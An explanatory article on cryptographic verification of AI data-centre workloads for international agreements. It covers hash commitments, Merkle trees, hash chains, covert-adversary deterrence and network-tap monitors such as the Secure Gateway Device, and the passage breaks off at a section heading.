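# Hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying what a computing system has run

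## The problem: checking a computer's work without seeing its data

Verifying a computation means establishing, from outside a machine, what it ran and whether the result is genuine. The prover operates the computers and must show what they ran, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. If the prover could hand over all its programs and data, the verifier would rerun the programs and compare results. Verification is much harder when the data are secret and the two parties distrust each other.

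A mild form of the problem already exists in commerce. A customer who uses a large AI model over the internet has no guarantee that the intended model produced the answer, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Rival states that signed an agreement on AI would face a severe form, and most of the designs discussed below were proposed for such agreements.

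Suppose the operator of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips has agreed to serve only approved models, such as those that have passed a fixed set of safety tests. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against a large body of data. Inference applies the finished weights to a request. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rate of 2,000 tokens per chip per second for a cluster of this size. At that rate, the operator sends out 400 million tokens every second. The verifier, perhaps a foreign government, wants assurance that approved models produced them all.

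### Why inspection and self-reporting fall short

Inspectors could walk through the building, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), think such visits could begin at once, given access. The visits would show whether the chips are where the operator says they are, but not what the chips compute. Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The same is true of serving an approved model and serving a forbidden one of similar size.

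Measurements from outside help only a little. Scher and Thiergart expect that telling workloads apart by their power consumption would be difficult if a state were trying to hide something. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses totals such as the amount of computation that went into a model or the split between training and inference. Cankaya expects that even accurate totals would not be enough to check compliance with a rule about approved models, and therefore calls for evidence fine enough to identify each single pass of data through a model.

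A verifier could check the work by reading the code and data, but it may be the party the operator least wants to show them to. In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier consists of a government and all its domestic companies, and it is trying to steal weights, code and training data. Weights are an attractive target because they are expensive to produce and fit on one disk. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 at about 810 gigabytes, and cites published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run of that class. States believe that the openness that would demonstrate their compliance also makes them less secure, a general difficulty that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the transparency-security tradeoff.

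Current rules largely depend on operators to report their own work truthfully. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that regulators learn that a model has crossed this threshold from the developer's own report. An operator with a reason to break a rule has the same reason to misreport. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that does not state an official UN position, concludes that self-reporting cannot replace external verification.

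The operator also has to prove that the chips did no undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into checking that the declared uses of the chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. In the example, the operator must show that an approved model wrote a given answer and also account for the rest of the chips' time, because a forbidden model could be running on a tenth of them. Even a complete account would cover only this data centre. Monitors there would not detect a second data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, and Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with separate remedies.

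### Hash functions and digital signatures

Two standard cryptographic tools make it possible to fix a record now and examine it later. A hash function turns data of any length, from a sentence to the contents of a disk, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data. The prover cannot later swap in other data (the commitment is binding), and, with some precautions, the verifier cannot read the data from the commitment (it is hiding).

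A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed an exact message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anybody can use to check the signature. If a monitoring device signs its hashes, the verifier can tell when someone has altered or replaced one in transit.

Neither tool shows that the data are true. An operator could invent a day of plausible traffic, hash it and sign the hashes, and every hash and signature would pass verification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer who produces all the commitments can likewise fabricate a consistent set for a training computation that never took place. The designs therefore need a witness that the prover does not control, and providing one is much of what makes them difficult.

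### Capture, commit, challenge, evaluate

Cankaya's draft sums up its method as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". One customer's request to the data centre shows how this works.

The first step is to capture the traffic. The request travels along a cable into a group of servers, and the answer leaves by the same cable. The monitor here is a network tap, which copies everything on the cable. It receives the request and the answer mixed with other traffic, such as file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' requests. The tap does not pick out or interpret the request. Keeping the device this simple leaves an attacker little to exploit, and nobody has to decide in advance which traffic will matter.

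The tap then commits to the traffic by hashing it in groups of packets and sending the verifier only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover an identical copy of that signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each party records the time of arrival itself. The prover stores the underlying traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that matches each object, such as the answer to a particular request, to its stretch of hashes.

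The verifier later picks some of the stored hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. When a request came in, the prover could not know whether that request would be checked. For each hash picked, it must now supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.

Evaluation takes place in an auditing environment, an isolated facility on the prover's premises, so the data never travel to the verifier. Each party's computers reassemble the request and the answer, check them against the hashes and the manifest, check that the declared model is on the approved list, and rerun it to see whether it gives the recorded answer. A short result leaves the facility only if both parties' computers produce the same verdict. If everything is in order, that result is by default no more than the list of challenged hashes. Cankaya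 suggests using zero-knowledge proofs instead once the technique is mature enough. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about them, and the verifier would need no equipment near the data.

Separating the record from its examination lets the parties examine an old record with newer software, as long as the hashes and the data behind them survive. A cheating operator would therefore have to guess which tricks later software will miss. The drawbacks are the storage required and the delay between an offence and its discovery.

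### The covert adversary

No monitoring system of this size will stop every conceivable form of cheating, so its designers need to specify what kind of cheater they have in mind. Most use the model from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), a paper on secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Cryptographers had mostly worked with two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, and a malicious party may do anything. Protecting against semi-honest parties takes little computation but gives weak security, while protocols that could withstand malicious ones were usually too slow to use at the time. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught.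 They thought this fairly described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1. If an adversary uses a strategy that cheats successfully with probability p, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed under this definition. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other party opens all but one to check that they are built correctly, which resembles a random challenge. With three copies and a similar threefold precaution for the inputs, ε is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 9/10.

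Suppose the data centre's operator gains G by cheating and loses L if the verifier detects the violation, which happens with probability q. Cheating leaves the operator worse off on average if q × L > G. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the loss has to exceed ten times the gain.

This form of the inequality assumes that an operator caught cheating keeps its gains. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition rules that out, and they remark that there is less reason not to rob a bank if the robbers may keep the money when caught. An audit after the fact is closer to that kind of robbery, since an operator caught in June still has whatever the hidden work produced in March. If detection wiped out the gain, the condition would be q × L > (1 − q) × G. At q = 0.9, the loss would then need to be only about 0.11 times the gain, against 1.11 times when the operator keeps it. The designs borrow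 Aumann and Lindell's adversary but not their theorems, so q for a physical facility is an estimate, whereas ε for a protocol follows from a proof.

People think the task is feasible because a covert attacker fails the first time it is detected, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being seen can keep trying every method until one works. The defender can therefore combine several imperfect checks until a covert attempt is no longer worth the risk. Cankaya cautions that the operator can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, practise in private, and try on the real system only what has worked reliably on the replica. This approach also can't deter a state that is ready to leave the agreement openly, or that values what it would gain above any penalty the others could impose. Monitoring such a state gives at best an early warning.

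Deterrence also depends on what happens after a hash fails to match. The cause may be cheating or a hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. From published figures on the training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues extrapolate that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. An operator that can blame the equipment is less deterred from cheating, but a verifier that treats every fault as a breach will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya and colleagues propose measuring a baseline of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure of stepwise disclosure that ends in a finding of error or malice, though their draft leaves that procedure to be worked out. Other states must also believe the finding, and in the basic covert model an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to an outsider. *Calling out cheaters*, a later cryptography paper, adds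 a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party.

### From the first proposal to the 2026 designs

Shavit's 2023 paper already treated the prover as a covert adversary, and proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors would later match against the developer's record of training. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 survey found that most of the mechanisms needed years of development, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes, and warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The same month, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified,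 but could be after five years of serious effort.

Two designs from June 2026 developed these outlines in more engineering detail. Cankaya and colleagues specified a gateway that hashes all traffic into and out of a data centre and contains no processor that both sides must trust. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combined network monitors with zero-knowledge proofs to verify training. They estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, a forecast that depends on thirteen open problems. Both designs exist only on paper, and the gateway has not yet been tested empirically.

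Governments have so far asked for checks without choosing a method. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI, one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He offered the help of Britain's AI Security Institute in independently evaluating companies' models, but did not propose cryptographic records or monitors in data centres. An evaluation covers only the model that the experts receive, and showing that the 200,000 chips are running that model and no other takes something like the four stages above. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported widely differing expert estimates of whether states could verify one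 another through hardware. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

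## Hash commitments: what they fix and what they leave open

The scheme above works only if its hashes are both binding, which protects the verifier, and hiding, which protects the prover.

### Binding and hiding as games

To commit to a message m, a sender picks a random string r and hands over

c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. To open the commitment, the sender reveals m and r, and the receiver recomputes the hash and compares it with c. One use is bidding for a contract, an example from Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*. The bidder doesn't want competitors to see the price early, and the client doesn't want the bidder to change it after the deadline.

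*Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023) defines binding and hiding as games against an attacker. In the binding game, the attacker plays a dishonest sender and wins by producing one commitment c and two openings, (m0, r0) and (m1, r1), that both hash to c although m0 and m1 differ. The scheme is binding if a feasible attacker almost never wins. In the hiding game, the attacker plays a curious receiver. It chooses two messages, the other side commits to one of them at random, and the attacker sees c and guesses which one it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is hiding if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than 1/2.

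Opening one commitment in two different ways requires two inputs with the same hash, called a collision, so the commitment is binding only if H is collision resistant. A monitored operator writes much of its own traffic, so it could search for two files with the same hash, send the forbidden one past the tap and later open the innocent one. With a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search takes around 2^128 attempts. By 2026, the best published shortcuts for SHA-256 worked only on versions reduced from 64 internal steps to 38 or fewer.

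Hiding depends on how unpredictable the input is. According to course slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, H(m) hides m only if m itself looks random, but H(m, r) hides even a predictable m as long as r looks random.

Rotem proves bounds for both games in the random oracle model, an idealisation that treats H as a truly random function. If r and the hash are each λ bits long, an attacker that computes q hashes wins the hiding game with probability at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q), and the binding game with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. One Bitcoin-mining chip computes about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. With that q and λ = 256, the attacker's advantage over blind guessing in the hiding game is at most about 4.5 × 10^−57, and its chance of breaking binding is at most about 2.3 × 10^−36.

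A real hash function is a fixed public algorithm, so these proofs do not strictly apply to it. Rotem notes that cryptographers have constructed artificial schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every actual hash function, though nobody has broken a natural scheme this way. Halevi and Micali pointed out in 1996 that collision resistance does not by itself give hiding, even with a random r, because a collision-resistant function may leak part of its input. For example, a function that outputs the SHA-256 hash followed by the first letter of the message is as collision-resistant as SHA-256, but it reveals that letter.

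Their own scheme avoids the problem. The sender picks a long random string x and a simple function h for which h(x) = m, then sends H(x) and a description of h. Even a receiver with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing about m, and the proof requires only that H be collision-resistant.

No commitment scheme can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If only one message fits the commitment c, a receiver with that power can find it by trying every possibility. If several fit, a sender with that power can find a second opening. The parties to an AI agreement have some reason to put hiding first, since a verifier can keep the hashes for decades and attack them with future machines, while the prover has to break binding before the challenge arrives. This reason is weaker if old records stay open to challenge for many years.

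### Guessing the message behind a hash

The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues hashes traffic as it passes, without adding a secret random value r. The prover's privacy then depends on how hard the traffic is to guess. If only ten messages are possible, the verifier can use a dictionary attack, hashing all ten to see which hash matches.

A salt, here meaning a public random string added to every input, prevents the attacker from building a table of hashes before learning the salt, which is why Rotem recommends one. The attacker can still guess inputs after learning the salt. To prevent that, the prover needs an r that is long, secret and fresh for each message.

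Chatbot answers are easy to guess in small pieces. Many services send each token to the customer as soon as it is ready, wrapped in a standard template of about 200 characters. A language model's vocabulary typically contains around 200,000 tokens. If each template fills one packet and the tap hashes every packet separately, the verifier can hash the template with each possible token and match the results to the tap's hashes, recovering the answer one token at a time.

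Putting more tokens behind each hash multiplies the possibilities, because n tokens can form (2 × 10^5)^n sequences. Cankaya and colleagues credit the attacker with a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, a rate taken from Bitcoin mining. In a month it computes about 5.2 × 10^20. Solving

(2 × 10^5)^n = 5.2 × 10^20

gives n ≈ 3.9. A month is thus enough for every sequence of three tokens and about a third of the sequences of four. A thousand chips raise n only to about 4.5, which suggests a minimum of five tokens.

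Real text is easier to guess than random tokens because few words can sensibly follow any given word. If the attacker needs to try only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, the equation becomes 1,000^n = 5.2 × 10^20, and n rises to about 7. Cankaya and colleagues therefore advise putting at least ten tokens in each template, or hashing many packets together, for example 100. With ten tokens per template, the customer sees the answer appear in small groups of words, but the researchers expect this to make little difference.

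How hard it is to guess ten hashed tokens depends heavily on the assumption of 1,000 candidates per token. That gives 10^30 possible sequences, which one chip would need about 160 million years to try. With 100 candidates per token, the same chip could try all 10^20 sequences in six days. A verifier with a language model could also try the most likely sequences first. Hashing 100 packets together is much safer, because even two candidates per token would allow about 10^30 sequences.

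Other assumptions in the calculation favour a verifier attempting this attack. Cankaya and colleagues expect a chip built for these longer inputs to run ten to a hundred times slower than a mining chip. For the attack to succeed, the verifier would also have to know which hashes are worth a month of effort and guess the timestamp and identifier that today's templates contain.

The timestamp probably gives little protection, because it counts whole seconds and the verifier notes when each hash arrives. A long random identifier would protect the message well, but the operator could hide data in random characters in outgoing traffic, and future templates may leave them out to save storage. Without them, the prover's privacy would have to come from hashing longer stretches of text at a time, or from a secret key in the tap, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

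### Merkle trees

A single hash can cover a large collection of records, but checking one record against it would normally require all the others. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. Suppose the prover has four records, R1 to R4, each the answer to one request. It hashes each record with its own random string, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

h1 = H(R1, r1), h2 = H(R2, r2), h3 = H(R3, r3), h4 = H(R4, r4)

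h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The verifier keeps only the root, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256. If it challenges the third record, the prover supplies R3, r3 and the hashes h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from R3 and r3, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the stored root, R3 was the third record when the prover built the tree. To pass off a different record, the prover would need a collision somewhere on this path.

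Opening one of four records takes two neighbouring hashes, and opening one of eight takes three. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash, so the path for n records has about log2 n hashes. With 32-byte hashes, the path has 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million records and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a billion. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets many internet standards, calls such a path an inclusion proof.

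The random strings are needed here as well, because the prover hands over h4 when it opens R3. If R4 were a short answer hashed without r4, the verifier could find it by hashing guesses until one matched h4.

In the training design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes one hash before it starts:

H(H(specification), root of the dataset, root of the initial weights)

The specification, which describes the model and the training procedure, stays private. Because the dataset and the weights each have a Merkle root, the trainer can later open a single batch of data or the weights of one layer without revealing the rest.

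The designer of a tree also has to decide how much data goes into each leaf, the lowest level of the tree. Opening a value means rehashing the whole leaf that contains it and then following the path to the root. Smaller leaves require less rehashing but make the path longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculated how many constraints it takes to open one value from a one-gigabyte message between servers inside a zero-knowledge proof. Constraints are the elementary equations that such a proof has to satisfy.

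| Data per leaf | Hashes in the path | Constraints for the path | Constraints for the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 25 | 190,000 | 7,500 | 200,000 |
| 16 KB | 16 | 120,000 | 1.9 million | 2 million |
| 64 KB | 14 | 105,000 | 7.5 million | 7.6 million |
| 1 MB | 10 | 75,000 | 120 million | 120 million |

Without a tree, the proof would have to rehash the entire gigabyte, which would take about 10^11 constraints. The smallest leaves take the least work to open, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer 16 to 64 KB because the tap has to track where each leaf begins and ends in the packet stream. With leaves of about a megabyte, the tap hashes at most 0.1% more data for a tree than for a single flat hash.

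### Hash chains

A Merkle tree suits a finished collection. Records that arrive over months also need a fixed order, and a hash chain provides one by including the previous hash in each new one. Starting from an agreed value a0, the prover computes

a_t = H(a_(t−1), c_t, t)

where c_t is the commitment made at step t. Suppose that the chain has four links, that the verifier holds a4, and that the prover now wants to replace c2. The new c2 gives a different a2. Since a2 is part of the input to a3, a3 changes too, and then a4, which no longer matches the verifier's copy. Deleting a link, adding one or swapping two has the same effect.

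The prover could quickly recompute the altered chain, so the protection depends entirely on the copy of a4 outside its control. The prover can still rewrite any links it has added since the verifier last received a value, and gaps in the chain need separate checks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build such a chain over a whole training run. Each link includes the step number, a commitment to the weights after that step, and a keyed hash of the step's network traffic. The links also carry a fixed text label, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for another purpose as part of the chain. The verifier signs the last value.

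To check one old record in a chain, someone who holds only the final value would need every later link, which could mean hundreds of thousands of hashes, compared with about twenty for a tree. The training design therefore uses trees within each step and a chain across the steps. Standards for public logs instead use a single tree that grows. A consistency proof, also a short list of hashes, shows that the newer tree still contains everything in the older one.

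### How much data one hash should cover

Cankaya and colleagues use the term "hashing boundary" for the amount of traffic each hash covers. At one extreme, the tap hashes every packet separately, which produces the most hashes to store but means each challenge requires little recomputation. At the other, it produces one hash a month, and checking that hash would take a month of recomputation.

In one example, each hash covers 150 packets, with one token in each packet. The first request produces a 120-token answer and the next a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the second hash starts at token 31 of the second answer. To open the first hash, the prover needs both requests, both answers and the exact point where the second answer was split.

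The example assumes that the answers leave one after the other. On a busy cable, packets for many customers are interleaved, and 100 consecutive packets could belong to nearly 100 conversations. With the wide boundary that protects against guessing, the prover could then have to repeat parts of nearly 100 computations for one challenge. Putting ten tokens in each packet reduces this work, because fewer packets then give the same protection.

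The boundary also determines how much the parties have to store. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume the most wasteful arrangement, in which every token travels in its own 200-byte template and every template gets its own 32-byte hash. Over a year this gives

2 × 10^8 tokens per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 hashes

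The verifier would have to store about 200 petabytes of hashes, and the prover about 1,260 petabytes of the original text (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At €500 per 28-terabyte disk, the prover's storage would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. For the 200,000-chip data centre in the earlier example, the storage and its cost would double.

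Cankaya and colleagues intend the estimate as a pessimistic upper bound. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the storage for hashes to 2 petabytes. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 fits into three bytes, so a prover that stored only the tokens and rebuilt the templates on demand would need about 19 petabytes instead of 1,260. The prover would have to rebuild the templates exactly, because one wrong character in a timestamp or identifier changes the hash.

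The verifier can store even less by using Merkle trees. If it built one tree over each hour's hashes and kept only the roots, it would store about 280 kilobytes a year. The prover would then supply the challenged hash along with about 40 others that link it to the root.

The €22.5 million estimate is optimistic in that it covers only the disks for a single copy, without servers, electricity or spares. A prover that loses a disk can no longer open the hashes that depended on it, so it would want at least a second copy. Even so, storage looks affordable for a service that mainly sends text. The estimate excludes images, video and large file transfers, which would add to the cost.

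Training records take more storage. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping a copy of the weights from each of the last 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes. Keeping every copy from a run of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The alternative is to save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, which works only if the recomputation reproduces every bit. The hashes stay valid even if the prover has lost or deleted the underlying data, so checking the hash chain would not detect the loss.

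### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the data are the same as when somebody made the hash, and that they existed by the time the verifier received the hash. Suppose the verifier keeps the hash of a model that passed its safety tests. A data centre can show that it holds a file with this hash, but the file would match even if no chip had ever loaded it. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, explain how a provider could prove that its answers come from a model it has committed to, which requires combining the commitment with a zero-knowledge proof about the computation. Even this wouldn't show that the model is allowed, because a forbidden model has an equally valid hash.

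A hash commitment fixes a file's contents but does not verify descriptions attached to the file. A trainer could commit to a file and falsely call it the training set. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their own initial commitment "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". To create that tie, they require the trainer to run one training step on samples the verifier picks and prove that it did so correctly.

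A commitment also doesn't show that the record is complete. The root of a tree is 32 bytes long whether the tree covers four records or five, and it contains no trace of a record that the prover left out. A tap improves on this because it hashes everything on its cable, regardless of what the prover wants to omit, but it misses traffic on other cables and work whose results never leave the building.

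A matching hash shows only that a particular answer went over the cable and that the declared model gives this answer. If another customer had asked the same question the day before, the operator could have sent the stored answer again and used the chips for something else. Cankaya and colleagues overlook this when they write that if the facility reproduces the traffic and gets the same hash, the cluster must originally have carried out the same workload. They argue that after enough such checks, the chips would have had no time left for hidden work, but resending stored answers could free up that time.

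## Monitors that record the commitments

An operator that resends a stored answer has computed it once, but an operator that makes all the commitments itself could invent the whole record without computing anything, until the verifier asked it to repeat a step. A more careful operator could pass every challenge by training a small permitted model on a tenth of its chips, committing to each step of that training honestly, and leaving the other chips' work out of the record.

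*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a scheme for proving facts about a training run even if the trainer is malicious and controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. It replaces trust in a compute-intensive training procedure with trust in some hashing steps that need little compute. Even with this cryptography, somebody must still make sure that those steps ran on the data the chips used, and in a data centre the prover owns the machines that do the hashing. An independent monitor solves this problem by computing the hashes from signals the prover cannot avoid producing.

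### Where to put the monitor

A monitor on the AI chip itself can observe the computation most directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists what it could read, including the contents of the chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, its internal counters and its power use. Memory is the most informative of these because it holds the weights and intermediate results. Power use is hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it reveals much less. A device plugged into a spare slot of the server could also read the memory, but other components sit between the two, and a sophisticated operator might feed the device false data.

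The network card is one step further out and connects a server to other servers. It handles all data sent over that connection and can also read the chips' memory directly. The card is easier to modify than the chip because operators can replace one maker's card with another's.

A tap on a cable needs no access to the server. The traffic it can capture depends on the cable, and *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares three kinds. The costs in the table are Cankaya's estimates as a share of the data centre's total cost. They cover the parts but not the guards needed to keep anyone from bypassing the taps.

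| Monitored place | What it can record | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or memory | Weights, intermediate results, instructions | Work on other chips | A trusted component in or next to every chip |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, memory contents | Traffic that stays inside a server, unless the card also reads memory | A trusted card in every server |
| Cables between servers | Intermediate results that chips exchange | Work inside one server or copper-wired rack | 0.2–1.5% of cost |
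| Cables to storage | Datasets read, weights loaded and saved | Work on data already loaded | 0.3–0.5% of cost |
| Uplink to the outside | Requests, answers, administrators' sessions | Work whose results stay inside | Less than 0.01% of cost |

The uplink is cheap because a chatbot sends out little data for the computing it needs. Cankaya calculates that a block of 256 Nvidia Hopper chips produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes for each token and its template, that comes to 96 megabytes a second, less than a tenth of what an ordinary 10-gigabit network card can handle. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic and estimates that the parts, about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, would cost $885,000. Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built from the same kind of blocks,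 cost about $9.3 billion.

Traffic between servers is so heavy that Cankaya considers only random sampling practical. An optical switch would connect the monitor to a different fibre from time to time. Cankaya puts the world's current stock of chips at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s. With one switch per block of 256 chips, that stock would need almost 59,000 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

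Data centres use copper instead of optical fibre over short distances, and nobody can split an electrical signal passively at these speeds. A copper tap has to receive the signal and send it out again, which adds delay and requires help from the company that makes the switches or signal repeaters. This blind spot is growing. Nvidia already sells racks in which copper joins 72 chips, and Cankaya expects that a planned rack with 576 could by itself train a model that would have counted as advanced in early 2026. Google's groups can exceed 9,000 chips, so a whole training run could finish without any data crossing a tap between groups.

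Even then, instructions must enter the building and results must leave it. Cankaya infers that a perfect record of the uplink would in theory make all other taps unnecessary. In practice, a hidden computation may produce a very short result, which could leave the building inside permitted traffic. Cankaya therefore proposes installing taps first on the uplink, then on the cables to storage, and finally on the cables between servers.

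### One packet through the Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, Cankaya and colleagues' monitor for the uplink, both records and alters the traffic. A customer's question arrives at the data centre encrypted, and a computer at the edge of the network decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind that computer, so it receives readable packets. Each packet has a payload, here a piece of the question, and a header with the addresses and numbers needed to deliver it.

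Headers can carry hidden messages. The customer's computer picks the port number for the reply, so a customer colluding with the operator could pick 5000 to signal a 0 and 5001 to signal a 1. At 1,000 requests a second, one bit per connection adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. When the data centre opens a connection itself, the operator typically has about 28,000 port numbers to choose from, so each choice can carry nearly 15 bits. Hashing the headers would not expose this, because all these port numbers are equally legitimate and recomputation could not show that one was wrong.

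The first stage of the gateway, called an active warden, therefore overwrites the customer's port number with a random one and keeps the original in a table. When a reply comes back, the warden checks its port numbers and restores the original so that it reaches the customer. The warden also replaces the number from which each connection starts counting its data, then shifts every later count in that connection by the same amount. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

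A fixed rule for choosing the new numbers would be simpler to check, but an outsider who can predict them may be able to hijack the connection. They have to be random, and neither party can be allowed to choose them alone, since it could use them to send messages. The gateway gets them from a coin-flip protocol. A device belonging to each party picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it, and once both commitments have arrived, both devices reveal their numbers. They combine the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ:

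prover's number: 1011

verifier's number: 0110

result: 1101

The result is random as long as at least one party picked its number at random. The commitments are hiding, so neither party can choose its number to suit the other's, and binding, so neither can change its number afterwards. A party that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other party would notice. The two devices prepare the numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip. The warden uses them in order, because if it could pick among them, its choice could again carry a message.

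The warden next holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule at the full speed of the link. Otherwise the operator could send a message by varying the gaps between packets. The delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer.

The payload also goes to a hash processor, which hashes it together with the other payloads in its group and sends the result towards the verifier over a separate fibre. The hash excludes the headers because the parties would otherwise have to keep them, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the storage.

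On the way, the hash passes through a device belonging to the prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends the hash on as new light at a time the device sets. A malicious hash processor therefore cannot add a message through the timing, wavelength or polarisation of its light. Cankaya's system draft also includes this conversion step. The answer to the customer's question travels the same route in reverse, with its own hash.

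### Which party has to trust which part

Passive optical splitters let each party check the other's devices. A splitter is made of two fibres fused together, or of light channels in a small glass chip, and sends part of the light down each branch. It has no logic that could favour one party. Isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the prover from using its branch to disturb the verifier's.

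The verifier relies on the hash processor, but the prover does not have to trust it, because a splitter gives the prover a copy of every hash to check. The prover relies on the device that re-times the hashes. Another splitter returns that device's output to the hash processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged, so the verifier does not have to trust the device.

Both parties can also check the warden. Each knows the jointly drawn numbers and can confirm that the warden put the right one in each header. The verifier might use its own gateway to alter the traffic, for example by inserting corrupted data into a training run. Cankaya proposes giving the prover a splitter on each side of the gateway, so that the prover can compare the traffic entering and leaving it.

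Each party therefore trusts its own processors and the glass. Cankaya and colleagues consider this a major advantage because they see no reliable way to convince two rival states to trust the same chip. They cite a 2026 survey of chip verification in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the silicon's chemical doping or swap a piece of silicon inside the package, and nobody could repair the chip after installation.

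The prover's check detects a leak but does not necessarily prevent it. If the hash processor tried to send out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights disguised as hashes, it would need about 25 billion false hashes, and the prover would notice the first. A 32-byte encryption key, however, fits into one false hash. To prevent such a leak, the prover could hold each hash in its re-timing device until it has finished its own calculation, although Cankaya and colleagues describe only passive observation at this point.

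The verifier's hash processor sits in the prover's building, so the prover might be able to open or replace it even if a manufacturer loyal to the verifier built it honestly. Cankaya suggests building each tap from several very simple devices that come from different supply chains and compare their hashes. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them at once, which is harder, but someone would still have to guard the devices.

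### Monitors that need a trusted chip

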